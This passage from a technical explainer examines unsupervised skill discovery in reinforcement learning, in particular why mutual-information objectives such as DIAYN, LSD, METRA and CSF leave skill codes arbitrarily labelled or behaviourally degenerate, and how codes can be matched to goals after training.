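Codes can also be continuous, such as an angle or a pair of coordinates, and a more general form of the same property applies to them. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues, 2019) states that mutual information stays the same under any smooth, invertible change to either variable. *MIM4DD* (2023), a paper on compressing training datasets, proves this. Mutual information depends on the ratio of the two variables' joint probability density to the product of their separate densities. Stretching or squeezing a variable multiplies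 the top and bottom of that ratio by the same factor, which cancels.

In skill learning, training draws the codes from a fixed distribution p(z), so a relabelled agent gets the same training score only if the relabelling preserves p(z). When the code is a compass bearing and every bearing is equally likely, any rotation preserves p(z).

Suppose the robot is on an open floor and the engineer reads its code as the bearing it should travel on. A robot that always travels 90 degrees clockwise of its code disobeys every command, yet it gets the same score as one that obeys them all. If training leaves the rotation to chance, the robot will travel within 10 degrees of the intended bearing in only one run out of 18. The robot may instead learn a mirror image of the intended bearings. If the reflection swaps east and west, the robot obeys commands to go due north or due south and gets all the others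 wrong.

Choi and colleagues demonstrated this freedom in a simulation of a point moving on a flat surface. The agent observed random mixtures of the point's coordinates x and y, such as w₁₁x + w₁₂y, so no single observation corresponded to a direction of movement. The codes were also points, drawn uniformly from a rectangle. To guess the code, the discriminator multiplied the observation by a learned matrix A and assumed that the true code lay near the result. Choi and colleagues tested whether A would undo the mixing. If A did so exactly, each code would be the coordinates of the place to which it sent the point.

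In the example they plot, A separated the two mixed coordinates into two perpendicular directions, and the guessed codes filled the rectangle. They report that the method could also recover the two dimensions from ten mixtures. The agent had identified the two dimensions of its world, and a straight line of codes corresponded to a straight line on the surface. But the match was only "up to rotation and reflection", so a user who asked for the top right corner could find the point in the bottom left.

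The shape the codes are drawn from limits how many such versions there can be. A rectangle with unequal sides fits onto itself in four ways: as it is, after half a turn, or mirrored along either axis. A square fits onto itself in eight. The linear discriminator also rules out many relabellings that mutual information would allow. If the codes came from a disc, for example, one could rotate each code by an angle that grew with its distance from the centre. The codes would remain evenly spread and the mutual information would not change, but straight lines of codes would become spirals. A flexible neural network could represent this twist, but a discriminator that can only multiply by a matrix cannot. The neat recovery of the two dimensions is therefore due in good part to the choice of a linear discriminator.

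### The same gap in representation learning

In representation learning, an encoder turns an image into a list of numbers that other software can use, for instance to recognise what the image shows. Several methods train encoders to maximise the mutual information between two views of the same image. Tschannen and colleagues tested whether this explains why the resulting encodings are useful. They split images of handwritten digits into top and bottom halves and encoded each half with an invertible network, meaning one whose input can always be recovered from its output. The mutual information between the two encodings therefore equals that between the two halves, which is the maximum possible, whatever the network's weights are.

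Tschannen and colleagues then trained a simple linear classifier to name the digit from the encoded top half. The classifier is right about 85 per cent of the time when given the raw pixels. They trained one invertible encoder to make the classifier's job as hard as possible, and the classifier did significantly worse than with raw pixels, even though the mutual information was still at its maximum. They point out that a lossless image format such as PNG would probably have a similar effect, since the compressed file contains the whole picture in a form that a linear classifier can hardly use.

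When Tschannen and colleagues instead trained the encoders with the usual estimates of mutual information, the classifier improved even though the true mutual information could not change, so the improvement must have come from how those estimates work in practice. In another test, a more flexible estimator came closer to the true mutual information but produced encodings barely better than raw pixels, while simpler, less accurate estimators produced better ones. They conclude that maximising mutual information is "clearly not sufficient" for learning good representations.

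Swapping two codes is enough to make both commands fail, because a user who sends a robot the command "room B" has no trained classifier to translate it. The digit classifier was trained on labelled images, so it could easily undo a rotation of the encoding or a swap of two of its numbers. The encoder had to scramble the image much more thoroughly to make the classifier fail.

Their results suggest a possible objection. If the estimators happened to favour useful encodings, the details of skill training might favour sensible codes too. Those details may well influence which behaviours the robot learns, or whether similar continuous codes lead to similar behaviour. But they can't single out the engineer's list from the other 23, because the four codes start out interchangeable and nothing in training refers to her list. To get the robot she wanted, she has to supply information that ties particular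 codes to particular rooms, such as labelled examples.

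## Which differences between skills satisfy the objective, and what do they leave out?

Mutual information depends on whether an observer can tell the codes apart, not on how different the behaviours are or whether they include the one the user wants. If none of the codes produces that behaviour, even a correct list of what each code does would not help the user.

### One centimetre or twenty metres

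Suppose a robot has two equally likely codes. Under code 1 it stands still at one spot, and under code 2 it stands still 1 centimetre to the right. If the discriminator can separate the two spots, it gives the true code a probability close to 1, and the robot earns about log 1 − log ½ = 0.69 nats per step. The robot would earn the same amount if the spots were 20 metres apart, so the objective doesn't reward the extra distance.

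Moving the spots further apart helps only until the discriminator can reliably tell them apart despite noise. If its position readings have a standard deviation of 1 centimetre and the spots are 1 centimetre apart, the best possible guess from one reading is wrong 31 per cent of the time. At 5 centimetres it is wrong 0.6 per cent of the time, and at 10 centimetres less than once in a million, so a larger gap adds practically nothing. In a simulator the readings are usually exact, so an even smaller gap can be enough.

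When Eysenbach and colleagues introduced DIAYN, they warned that "a slight difference in states makes two skills distinguishable", but not necessarily diverse in a meaningful way. Their remedy is the randomness term, which makes a skill wander into states that another skill visits unless the two are far apart. The gap needed depends on how far random actions move the robot. If random joint movements hardly move its body, a small gap is still enough to tell the skills apart.

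Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, found that the remedy often fails. They argue that the objective has infinitely many best solutions and that training will find whichever is easiest, usually a set of static poses. They trained DIAYN with soft actor-critic, which includes the randomness term. With continuous codes, the simulated ant learned to hold various postures on the spot. For both the ant and the half-cheetah, the state had changed less by the end of an episode with DIAYN or DADS, another mutual information method, than with a policy that acts at random.

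In one test, a second policy had to get the half-cheetah over hurdles by choosing among eight learned skills. It did worse with DIAYN or DADS skills trained for 2 million episodes than with those trained for 500,000.

Eysenbach and colleagues' own half-cheetah learned to run and flip. This is compatible with the result in which training produced poses, because the objective can rate running and posing equally. Details such as the weight on randomness may decide which one training finds. Cui and colleagues reported motionless quadrupeds in 2026, so the problem is not limited to older experiments.

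Restricting the discriminator's input is one way to rule out poses. For a task where the ant had to visit waypoints, Eysenbach and colleagues gave the discriminator only the ant's centre of mass, and performance improved. But someone has to know in advance that position is what matters, and the restriction removes any incentive to learn behaviours that don't move the centre of mass.

### Half a grid for each code

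A skill can also be too vague to be useful. An example is Eysenbach and colleagues' square grid, which two skills divide into halves. It has N × N cells. The agent moves up, down, left or right, and stays in place if it tries to leave the grid. Under code 1 it spends equal time in every cell of the top half, and under code 2 in every cell of the bottom half. Each half has N²/2 cells, so the share of time in any one cell of the agent's own half is

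p(cell | code) = 2/N²

The mutual information is log 2, or 0.69 nats, the maximum for two codes.

With N = 10, each half has 50 cells. A user who wants the agent in the top left corner should choose code 1, because code 2 never leads there. Even with code 1, the agent will be in that corner only 2 per cent of the time. A policy trained to reach the corner could stay there by pushing against the wall.

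With more codes, each skill can cover a smaller area. The table divides the 10 × 10 grid evenly among the codes and, like Eysenbach and colleagues' proof, does not count the time the agent takes to reach its area.

| Number of codes | Cells per code | Mutual information | Time in a given cell under the best code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 0.69 nats | 2% |
| 4 | 25 | 1.39 nats | 4% |
| 10 | 10 | 2.30 nats | 10% |
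| 50 | 2 | 3.91 nats | 50% |

Every row has the highest possible score for its number of codes. With 50 codes, the agent shuttles between two neighbouring cells.

The paper's main text calls the even split the unique optimum, but its appendix proves only that the split is one optimum when the objective leaves out the randomness term. Two skills that push into opposite corners also score log 2, but they would suit only a user who wants one of those corners.

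The randomness term is meant to push skills apart, but it also makes each skill less precise because it favours the even split. In a corner, only two of the four actions keep the agent in place, so a skill that stays there can have at most log 2 = 0.69 nats of randomness. A skill that moves freely can have up to log 4 = 1.39 nats. Eysenbach and colleagues show that with the term included, the even split comes within (log 4)/2N of the best possible total, a gap of at most 0.07 nats for N = 10.

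### Skills at the corners of a polytope

In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) addressed whether every useful behaviour would get a code if there were plenty of codes. They treated each policy as a point whose coordinates are the shares of time the policy spends in each state, with earlier visits counting more.

Suppose a robot rides a faulty lift in a building with three floors. At every step it presses one of three buttons, and the lift takes it to a random floor with these probabilities:

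| Button | Floor 1 | Floor 2 | Floor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| 3 | 40% | 40% | 20% |

If we ignore the starting floor, the point for a robot that always presses the same button is that button's row. The point for a robot that varies its buttons is a weighted average of the rows, so the achievable points fill a triangle with the three single-button policies at its corners. In general, some policy can achieve any mixture of achievable points, and these points form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and sharp corners called vertices.

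If a reward depends only on the state, a policy's average reward is the sum of each state's reward times the share of time the policy spends there. This sum always reaches its maximum at a vertex, though other points may tie. Every vertex is also the best point for some reward. Button 3 is the best choice for a reward of 1 on floor 3 and 0 elsewhere, because it puts the robot there 20 per cent of the time.

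Mutual information can be written as an average distance:

I(S;Z) = average over codes of KL(p(s|z) ‖ p(s))

p(s|z) is the point for one skill, p(s) is the average point over all skills, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Skills far from the average therefore score higher. A skill inside the polytope mixes the behaviour of several vertices, and splitting it into separate skills at those vertices raises the score. So when training can use any policy, the skills end up at vertices, and each skill is the best policy for some reward.

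But not every vertex gets a skill. If the robot uses buttons 1 and 2 equally often, its average point is 45, 45 and 10 per cent. Buttons 1 and 2 are each 0.45 bits from that average, but button 3 is only 0.06 bits away. Adding button 3 and using all three equally would lower the mutual information from 0.45 to 0.31 bits. The solution with the most mutual information therefore leaves out button 3, so a user who wants floor 3 gets it 10 per cent of the time instead of the 20 per cent that button 3 would give.

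An extra code would not help this user. If there are three codes and they must be equally likely, as in DIAYN, giving the third code to button 3 yields 0.31 bits. Giving it to button 1, which already has a code, yields 0.40 bits, so maximizing the objective duplicates that skill and leaves out button 3.

Eysenbach and colleagues also derive a limit on the number of distinct skills. At the optimum, all skills in use are equally far from the average, since otherwise using the farther ones more often would increase the objective. With |S| states, the average point has |S| − 1 free coordinates, because the shares add up to 1, and the common distance brings the number of unknowns to |S|. Each skill adds one equation, so there can be at most |S| distinct skills, unless a further skill happens to satisfy its equation by coincidence.

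There can be up to |A|^|S| vertices, where |A| is the number of actions, because a deterministic policy picks one action in each state. A 10 × 10 grid with four actions has at most 100 skills, while the upper bound on vertices is 4^100, or about 10^60. The actual number of vertices can be far lower, as in the lift, which has 27 deterministic policies but only three vertices. Still, in general, maximizing mutual information will miss some optimal policies. Letting the observer see actions as well as states raises the limit on skills, but in Eysenbach and colleagues' counterexample, maximizing mutual information still found only three of six vertices.

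The even halves of the grid are not vertices. They reach the maximum only because two codes cannot score more than log 2.

### A guarantee about learning a new task

The same paper proves a more favourable result about the average point. An agent starts with some distribution over states, ρ. Someone then reveals a reward, chosen to be as awkward as possible, and the agent moves to a new distribution ρ*. Its cost is

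regret + KL(ρ* ‖ ρ)

where the regret is how far its reward falls short of the best achievable. The starting distribution with the lowest worst-case cost is the average over the skills that maximise mutual information. The worst-case cost equals that maximum. In the lift, the best start is 45, 45 and 10 per cent.

Eysenbach and colleagues explain that pushing skills apart produces a good starting point because maximising mutual information also pulls the average towards the policy farthest from it. As a result, no policy is too far from the average to reach.

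The guarantee assumes that the agent can adjust its distribution over states directly. Eysenbach and colleagues call this idealised, since a real agent has to collect data and adjust a policy's parameters. They also treat each skill as having its own parameters, whereas real skills share one network. Most importantly for a user giving commands, the guarantee covers learning after a reward has specified the task, so there may be no existing skill code that already performs it.

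### Rewarding distance

Park and colleagues' 2022 method, LSD (Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery), rewards the agent for travelling far. It starts from a version of VIC's objective in which the code z is a vector. A learned function φ turns each state into a vector of the same size, and the discriminator guesses that the code is near φ(s_T) − φ(s_0), the displacement from the first state to the last. With a normal distribution for the guess, the log probability is, up to a constant,

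−½‖z − (φ(s_T) − φ(s_0))‖²

Multiplying out the square, and dropping ‖z‖² because its average is fixed, gives

(φ(s_T) − φ(s_0))ᵀz − ½‖φ(s_T) − φ(s_0)‖²

The first part is large when the displacement points in the direction of the code. The second part penalises long displacements. LSD keeps only the first part. On its own this would be easy to exploit, since φ could multiply every vector by a million, so LSD adds a constraint:

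‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖

The displacement in φ can then be no longer than the actual change in the state.

Suppose the code is either −1 or +1, and the robot starts midway between the two spots the codes send it to. If the spots are 1 centimetre apart, the robot moves half a centimetre and its LSD score is at most 0.005, with distance in metres. If they are 20 metres apart, the score can reach 10. The maximum score is 2,000 times higher for the second pair, although the mutual information is 1 bit for both.

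φ also provides a way to choose a code for a target state g. From state s, the software picks the code that points along φ(g) − φ(s). Park and colleagues tested this with a point that moves across a plane. Training episodes lasted 10 steps. In the test, the point had 100 steps to reach a goal drawn at random from a square around its start. The table shows how often it succeeded without further training. In the last column, DIAYN's policy received the code but not the point's position.

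| Largest goal coordinate | LSD | DIAYN | DIAYN without position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 41% | 100% |
| 20 | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| 40 | 100% | 12% | 35% |
| 80 | 92% | 5% | 15% |

In the first row, where the goals lie within the area covered in training, one version of DIAYN does as well as LSD. LSD does better on more distant goals, partly because of how each method picks a code. LSD's codes are directions, which work from anywhere, while DIAYN's discriminator associates codes with absolute positions and has to extrapolate for positions outside its training data.

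With continuous codes, LSD mainly trains the agent to travel as far as possible, and on the ant φ had almost no correlation with the angles of the leg joints. With 16 discrete codes, the ant learned five ways of moving around, six rotations, three poses and two flips. LSD also needs a meaningful distance between states, which camera images don't provide. For example, if a lamp goes out, every pixel may change even though the robot hasn't moved.

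*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) replaced this distance with the smallest number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to another. The reward has the same form, but the constraint now limits the change in φ to at most 1 per step. Switching off the lamp counts as one step, however many pixels it changes. Park and colleagues derive the method from a variant of mutual information that replaces the Kullback-Leibler divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart outcomes are.

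"METRA: Scalable Unsupervised RL with Metric-Aware Abstraction" compares METRA with 11 earlier methods on five simulated tasks. In two of the tasks, a four-legged robot and a humanoid had to learn from camera images of 64 × 64 pixels. METRA was the only method that learned to move in various directions in both. The methods that did not include DIAYN and CIC, which combines mutual information with a bonus for exploration.

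Park and colleagues note that distance under φ is the same in both directions. If dropping off a ledge takes one step and climbing back takes 50, φ has to place the two states at most 1 apart, so there is little reward for going over the ledge. They also give the example of a code with only two dimensions, which can capture running in all directions without covering every leg pose. A gripper that closes on a cup and one that closes just beside it may also differ by only a step or two. This difference can matter most to the user, but the agent needs something like human feedback, language or a reference motion to learn that it does.

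### Does mutual information need the distance?

In *Can a MISL Fly?* (MISL stands for mutual information skill learning), Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) argue that METRA's success does not depend on the Wasserstein distance. They first point out that METRA's software enforces the constraint on φ only on average, not for every pair of neighbouring states. After long training on the ant, the average squared change in φ per step was 0.9884, close to the limit of 1, but individual changes varied widely.

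With the constraint applied in this way, they show that METRA's training of φ closely approximates contrastive learning, in which a model learns to match items that belong together and to separate those that don't. Here the items are codes and the steps taken under them. Contrastive learning maximises a lower bound on the mutual information between codes and steps:

average of Δφᵀz − average of log E[exp(Δφᵀz′)]

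Δφ is the change in φ over one step, z is the code in use, and E averages over codes z′ drawn at random. The first term rewards steps that match z, and subtracting the second penalises steps that would also match other codes.

METRA, however, uses only the first term as the reward when it trains the policy. The missing term, which Zheng and colleagues call "anti-exploration", limits how much the reward grows with longer steps once the code is clear. For example, with two-dimensional codes of length 1 and a step that points exactly along its code, increasing the step's length in φ from 1 to 10 raises the first term from 1 to 10. With both terms, the reward rises only from 0.76 to 2.06.

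Zheng and colleagues built a simpler method, contrastive successor features (CSF), which trains φ on the full bound and the policy on the first term alone. They compared it with METRA on six tasks, with ten training runs each. CSF matched METRA on four tasks in the area or number of subtasks covered, did much better with a robot arm and did worse with a quadruped. They also tested how well agents reached goals without further training, measured by the share of time spent at the goal. CSF was ahead on the ant and somewhat behind on the quadruped, the humanoid and a kitchen task.

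CSF failed to discover skills on the ant when the full bound was used as the reward, as is usual in mutual information methods. Replacing the product Δφᵀz with other formulas for matching steps to codes was "catastrophic" for performance, although these formulas can also give lower bounds on mutual information.

Their results support the claim that METRA fits within a mutual information framework, but also confirm that mutual information alone is not enough. By their account, the policy's reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between codes and steps minus the information that Δφ retains about the steps. The good results depend on that subtraction and on the choice of formula. This resembles Tschannen and colleagues' finding that the usefulness of learned image encodings depends on how one estimates mutual information.

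Neither METRA nor CSF performed consistently in a game where the agent had to move between five rooms through doors and corridors. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the random layouts, the limited view or the small set of discrete actions caused the inconsistency.

### Far apart and still unnamed

Rewarding distance does not give the codes names. Suppose METRA has learned two-dimensional codes, and someone rotates both φ and the codes by 90 degrees. If R is the rotation, then

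(Rφ(s′) − Rφ(s))ᵀRz = (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz

so the reward is unchanged. Lengths in φ are unchanged too, so the constraint still holds, and codes drawn evenly from all directions remain evenly spread. The code that sends the ant east after one training run may send it north after another. This is the same freedom that lets a mutual information method shuffle its codes, except that the ant now travels much farther in the wrong direction.

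Choosing a code through φ avoids this problem when the user can supply a target state. If φ and the codes rotate together, φ(g) − φ(s) rotates with them and still points to the right code. But the method can work only for differences that φ has retained. Suppose the target is the ant's current position with one leg raised. If φ hardly responds to leg joints, φ(g) − φ(s) will be close to zero and its direction will be mostly arbitrary. The software then scales it up to a code of normal length, and the ant will probably walk away instead of raising its leg.

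## Can the meaning of each code be read off after training?

The permutation argument shows that nobody can know before training which code will lead to which room, but an engineer can find out afterwards. With the shifting robot, which always goes one room too far, she can run each code once, note where the robot stops, and write a new list that pairs code 4 with room A, code 1 with room B, code 2 with room C and code 3 with room D. Three runs are enough if she knows that every code has its own room, because the last code must lead to the remaining room. When she chooses codes from the new list, the robot obeys every command, although its policy hasn't changed.

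So arbitrary names don't harm this robot's user, as long as someone makes the dictionary. But the dictionary only reorders the rows of the command-behaviour matrix, so it helps only if some row already contains the behaviour the user wants. A dictionary could not add the code for room D that the sharing robot lacks.

If there are few codes, a person can list what each one does by watching the agent. Running each of the Unitree A1 robot's 100 skills for 20 seconds takes about 33 minutes, plus the time to decide what each skill is good for. With thousands of codes, or continuous ones, the search requires software.

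### Looking up a code with the discriminator

Training has already produced a model that links states to codes, namely the discriminator. Eysenbach and colleagues use it to imitate a demonstration, which consists of a sequence of states s₁, …, s_N without the actions that led to them. They choose the code

ẑ = argmax_z ∏ q(z|s_t)

For each code, the software multiplies the probabilities that the discriminator gives that code in every state of the demonstration. It then chooses the code with the largest product.

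Suppose the demonstration for the four-room robot has two positions in the corridor and two in room B. At each corridor position, the discriminator assigns every code a probability of 25 per cent, so these positions multiply all four products by the same factor and don't affect which code is chosen. At each position in room B, it assigns 97 per cent to code 1 and 1 per cent to each of the others. Code 1's product is therefore about 9,400 times as large as any other code's.

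The formula follows from Bayes' rule. When all codes are equally likely and the discriminator is perfect, q(z|s) is proportional to p(s|z), the probability of the state under that code. The chosen code is therefore the one whose skill is most likely to produce the demonstrated states, if we treat the states as independent draws. The order of the states doesn't matter, so a list of positions gets the same code forwards and backwards.

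Eysenbach and colleagues tried this on the half-cheetah with four demonstrations. The selected skills imitated standing upright, flipping and falling on its face, but not a handstand. Such a failure could occur because none of the skills was a handstand, or because one was and the discriminator picked another. The formula always returns a code, so it can't distinguish between these causes.

A larger test covered 600 imitation tasks on simple control problems. The higher the discriminator's score for the chosen code, the closer the imitation came to the demonstration. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that a user in a safety-critical setting could decline tasks with low scores. Versions with 5 skills imitated less closely than versions with 50. But the demonstrations came from other training runs of DIAYN, so they showed the kind of behaviour that DIAYN tends to learn, which a person's demonstration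 might not.

The score is also limited in principle because it compares the codes with one another and doesn't measure how well the best one fits the demonstration. If two codes split a 10 × 10 grid into halves, a demonstration of staying in the top left corner gives a perfect score to code 1, whose half includes that corner, although code 1's skill spends only 2 per cent of its time there.

### Trying every code against a reward

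If the user can write a reward for the task, the software can run every skill and keep the one that scores highest. This tests what the skills do instead of relying on the discriminator's estimate. It also shows when no skill does the task, because every code then gets a low score. The search takes at least one episode per code, and more if a skill's results vary between episodes. The reward has to define what counts as success, which is what the meaning map is for.

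Eysenbach and colleagues took the best skill for each benchmark task and trained it further on the task's reward. They copied the policy and the network that predicts future reward. On average over five random seeds, the half-cheetah, the hopper and the ant all learned their tasks faster this way than from random weights. They didn't count the steps spent learning the skills in this comparison.

The ant is the clearest example of the three. None of its skills beat an untrained policy that does nothing, so even the best code was a poor match for the command "run forward", though it was a good starting point for fine-tuning. Because fine-tuning on the reward changed the behaviour after the code was chosen, the result shows that the skills contain useful movement, but not that someone could have found the right behaviour just by choosing a code.

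### A controller that learns which code to run

For tasks that need several skills in turn, Eysenbach and colleagues train a second policy, the meta-controller, which observes the state and picks a code. The corresponding skill then runs for a fixed number of steps before the meta-controller picks again. The meta-controller learns from the task reward which codes are useful in which states.

In a first test, a point had to reach one of 25 goals spread evenly over a box, with a penalty equal to its squared distance from the goal. The controller only had to choose one code per goal, so it amounted to a lookup table from goals to codes, learned by trial and error. The reward rose with the number of skills.

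Two harder tasks used simulated robots. The half-cheetah had to clear hurdles 25 centimetres high, and a controller chose a skill every 10 steps. The ant had to visit five waypoints at the corners of a 4-metre square in the right order. Its controller chose a skill every 100 steps and received one point of reward for each waypoint. DIAYN with a controller did better on both tasks than three methods that learned the task without separate skills. The ant's skills all moved it along curves, but a controller can chain curves together.

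The codes don't need names for the controller to use them, since it would learn equally well if they were shuffled. But it learns only what its own task requires. A controller trained on hurdles may not have learned which code makes the cheetah lie down, so a user with a new command has to supply a new reward and train again.

How easily a controller learns also depends on how the codes divide behaviour. *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2024) splits the state into factors and gives each factor its own component of the code, while keeping a reward like DIAYN's. DIAYN is the special case with one factor and one component. The method did about as well as earlier ones on a simple walking robot, but significantly better on tasks that required coordinated control of several factors. One possible reason is that splitting the code reduces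 the number of entries needed. If a robot has ten arm movements and ten ways of driving, a single list needs 100 entries to cover every combination, whereas two separate lists need 20 in total.

### Measuring the distance to the target

How well does lookup work in general? Choi and colleagues proposed a measure called latent goal reaching, which treats a skill-learning agent as if it were a goal-reaching one. For each state in a set of targets, the procedure is:

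1. Give the target state to the discriminator and take the code it returns.
2. Run the skill with that code for a fixed number of steps.
3. Measure the distance between the state the agent has reached and the target.

The result is the average distance over all targets, so lower is better. Discriminator accuracy uses no external targets. It is measured by starting from a code, running the skill, and checking whether the discriminator can recover that code from the state.

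Shuffling the codes the same way in both the policy and the discriminator changes neither measure. This is correct for latent goal reaching, where the discriminator looks up the code for a target state. After the shuffle, it returns a different code for room B, but the policy runs the same skill under that code, so the robot ends in the same place. The codes can be arbitrary because the goal is given as a state. Any remaining error comes from a missing or imprecise skill or from a wrong lookup.

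High discriminator accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for a successful lookup. If four codes make the robot hold four different poses in the corridor, the discriminator can be right every time, but a lookup for room B will fail. If the robot instead has 1,000 codes, with 250 leading to each room, even the best discriminator can recover the exact code only 0.4 per cent of the time (1 in 250), but a lookup for any room will return a code that works.

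### DIAYN's scores on three simulated bodies

Choi and colleagues trained DIAYN for 10 million steps on the half-cheetah, the ant and a humanoid, with between 10 and 1,000 codes. They compared the state reached with the target by velocity alone. The figures below are for plain DIAYN, though their table also includes a variant with goal relabelling. "Accuracy" is the discriminator's accuracy, with a maximum of 1, and "error" is the squared error in velocity.

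| Codes | Half-cheetah accuracy | Half-cheetah error | Ant accuracy | Ant error | Humanoid accuracy | Humanoid error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.963 | 0.800 | 0.806 | 0.529 | 0.922 | 0.523 |
| 20 | 0.920 | 1.125 | 0.763 | 0.610 | 0.768 | 0.315 |
| 50 | 0.827 | 0.673 | 0.523 | 0.402 | 0.549 | 0.268 |
| 200 | 0.801 | 0.698 | 0.113 | 0.396 | 0.337 | 0.208 |
| 1,000 | 0.176 | 1.156 | 0.005 | 0.434 | 0.101 | 0.325 |

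The discriminator's accuracy is evidently a poor guide to whether an agent can reach a given target. Accuracy falls steadily as the number of codes grows, but the error doesn't rise with it. On the ant, going from 10 codes to 1,000 cuts accuracy from 81 per cent to half a per cent, while the error drops by 18 per cent. The humanoid has its lowest error with 200 codes, where accuracy is only a third.

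A difference of 0.1 may be noise, because the learning curves for these experiments average three random seeds and the table gives no spread. The values in the half-cheetah's column go up and down, which also suggests noise. The table therefore doesn't show that more codes make the ant follow its goal more closely.

The errors also depend on the choice of targets. Choi and colleagues trained expert policies to move at set velocities, from −2 to 2 in each direction, and sampled six states from each expert. That gave 294 targets for the ant and the humanoid and 42 for the half-cheetah, which moves along one line. Only velocity counts toward the error, so a target with one leg raised is treated the same as one at the same velocity with all four feet on the ground.

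Squared error can also favour an agent that barely moves. If the target is an ant walking east at 1 metre per second, a motionless ant has an error of 1, while ants walking north and west at the same speed have errors of 2 and 4. Choi and colleagues give no score for a motionless robot, but some of their other results suggest that this matters. On the ant, two versions with continuous codes had average training rewards of −18.5 and −25.1, while better-trained versions had positive rewards. Yet the first two had velocity errors of 0.306 and 0.307, lower than any of DIAYN's.

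Those two ants may have hardly moved. That would explain the low errors only if velocities in the sampled states were much lower than the experts' nominal velocities, because a motionless robot scored against the nominal velocities would have an average error of 1.5 in each direction. Scoring a robot with its motors switched off would show whether standing still produces errors that low.

Zheng and colleagues later tested lookup with ten random seeds, measuring the share of an episode that the agent spends at its goal. An agent that stands still scores zero unless it is already at the goal. DIAYN did about as well as newer methods on the half-cheetah, but METRA and CSF did best on the humanoid.

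### A goal image with a robot arm in it

Many users would find it easier to supply a picture of the result they want than a list of velocities. In *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models*, Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues (2021) tested DIAYN with goal images to compare it with their own agent, LEXA. LEXA learns a model of its environment from images and trains one policy to explore and another to reach goal images. They gave DIAYN the same kind of model and LEXA's exploring policy. DIAYN's codes were vectors of 16 numbers, and a learned predictor turned the goal image into a code.

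The table shows how often each agent reached the goal, as a percentage. One version of LEXA measures the distance to the goal by comparing internal representations of the images, and the other by estimating the number of steps between them.

| Task | DIAYN | LEXA, image distance | LEXA, step distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen objects | 0.00 | 6.02 | 37.50 |
| Blocks and bins | 13.69 | 45.83 | 69.44 |
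| Quadruped poses | 13.81 | 56.11 | 31.39 |
| Walker poses | 0.28 | 73.06 | 36.72 |

With the blocks and bins, Mendonca and colleagues observed that the looked-up skill worked for simple reaching, where the picture shows only a new arm position. On harder tasks such as pushing a block, the agent moved its arm to the position in the picture but did not move the block.

A plausible explanation is that the arm alone revealed the code. If the skills differ in where the arm goes but rarely move a block, the predictor can recover the code without using the block's position. Moving the block in a goal image then barely changes the predicted code. Mendonca and colleagues describe a similar effect in LEXA's image distance, which puts too much weight on the arm because the arm is easy to control.

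The comparison tests more than lookup. Mendonca and colleagues report that DIAYN failed to learn a diverse set of skills even with their explorer's data, so for many goals there was probably no right code to find. They also implemented DIAYN themselves, although they say they tried several versions of the competing methods and reported the best.

Designers sometimes hide part of the state from the discriminator on purpose. If the discriminator receives only the ant's centre of mass, it returns the same code for every pose at a given position, so a user can look up the code for a position but not for a pose.

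### Targets that no skill has reached

A discriminator's probabilities add up to 1 in every state, including states the agent has never visited. In those states the model extrapolates, and it may give one code a very high probability. Choi and colleagues mapped the discriminator's choices for a point moving in a box, using 20 codes. The discriminator was right more than 90 per cent of the time, but the borders between codes were very jagged because it had fitted nearly random movements from early in training. Two targets side by side could therefore get different codes. Limiting how sharply the discriminator's output can change with its input made the borders smoother and raised its accuracy from 91 to 96 per cent.

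With discrete codes, a small error in the lookup can have a large effect. Aubret and colleagues point out that such codes carry no information about which skills are close to each other. Code 8 may lead to the opposite end of the building from code 7.

Sometimes no code produces the desired behavior. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025) describes a navigation problem in which none of DIAYN's skills reached the goal because the skills had too many other distinct states to occupy. More training data led to overfitting.

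Continuous codes can also have this problem. *Efficient Skill Discovery via Regret-Aware Optimization* (2025) compares lookup in two mazes of similar shape, one for a simple point and one for an ant, whose state has many more dimensions. The paper's method had the highest success rate in both, but its advantage in final distance was smaller for the ant. The paper's explanation is that the ant's goal states more often lay outside the training data, so the agent misread them and set off in a poor or wrong direction.

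A quadruped experiment in *Constrained Skill Discovery* (2024) largely avoids this difficulty. The software computes the code as φ(target) − φ(current state), much as LSD does. To build the target, it copies the robot's current state and changes only the position of the body, so the target is less likely to be a combination of values that training never covered. The software also recomputes the code at every step. With a fixed code, the robot would cross the goal and keep walking, but with the updates it reached the goal accurately and stopped there.

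### Codes that change during training

A dictionary of code meanings describes the policy at one point in training. As training continues, the skill under a given code can move to another part of the building, so an entry that was correct may become wrong. Choi and colleagues therefore use the latest version of the discriminator whenever they need to turn a state into a code.

Even the latest discriminator can be out of date. According to Zheng and colleagues, the discriminator is usually fitted to data from earlier behaviour to approximate what the current policy does. If code 3 used to send the agent to room B and has just started sending it to room D, most of the stored episodes still link the code to B. The engineer can remove this lag by freezing the policy and then fitting the discriminator to fresh episodes, but any later training can bring it back. Because all the skills share one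 network, improving one skill may also change the others.

A list of what each code means can't be relied on after the agent is retrained from scratch. Eysenbach and colleagues found that changing the random seed had no noticeable effect on the skills DIAYN learned, but which code goes with which skill is arbitrary in each run. Even if two runs of the four-room robot produce the same four skills, a list from the first run has only a 1 in 24 chance of matching the second.

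## What fixes the meaning when the goal is a state, an image or a sentence?

Instead of keeping a dictionary of codes, an engineer can give the robot the goal itself. Suppose the four rooms lie along the corridor at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the command is the position where the robot should end. This command has a meaning before training starts. But if training still only maximises mutual information, now between the goal and the final state, it doesn't specifically reward the robot for ending at the position it was given.

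### Positions used as labels

The shifting robot now goes to position 1 when told 0, to 2 when told 1, to 3 when told 2, and to 0 when told 3. Its mutual information is still 2 bits, the same as for a robot that obeys. The permutation proof applies because it uses every command only as a label, and a position can be a label just as a code can. A learned discriminator will learn to predict goal 0 from position 1, so the robot will be rewarded for being there when told 0.

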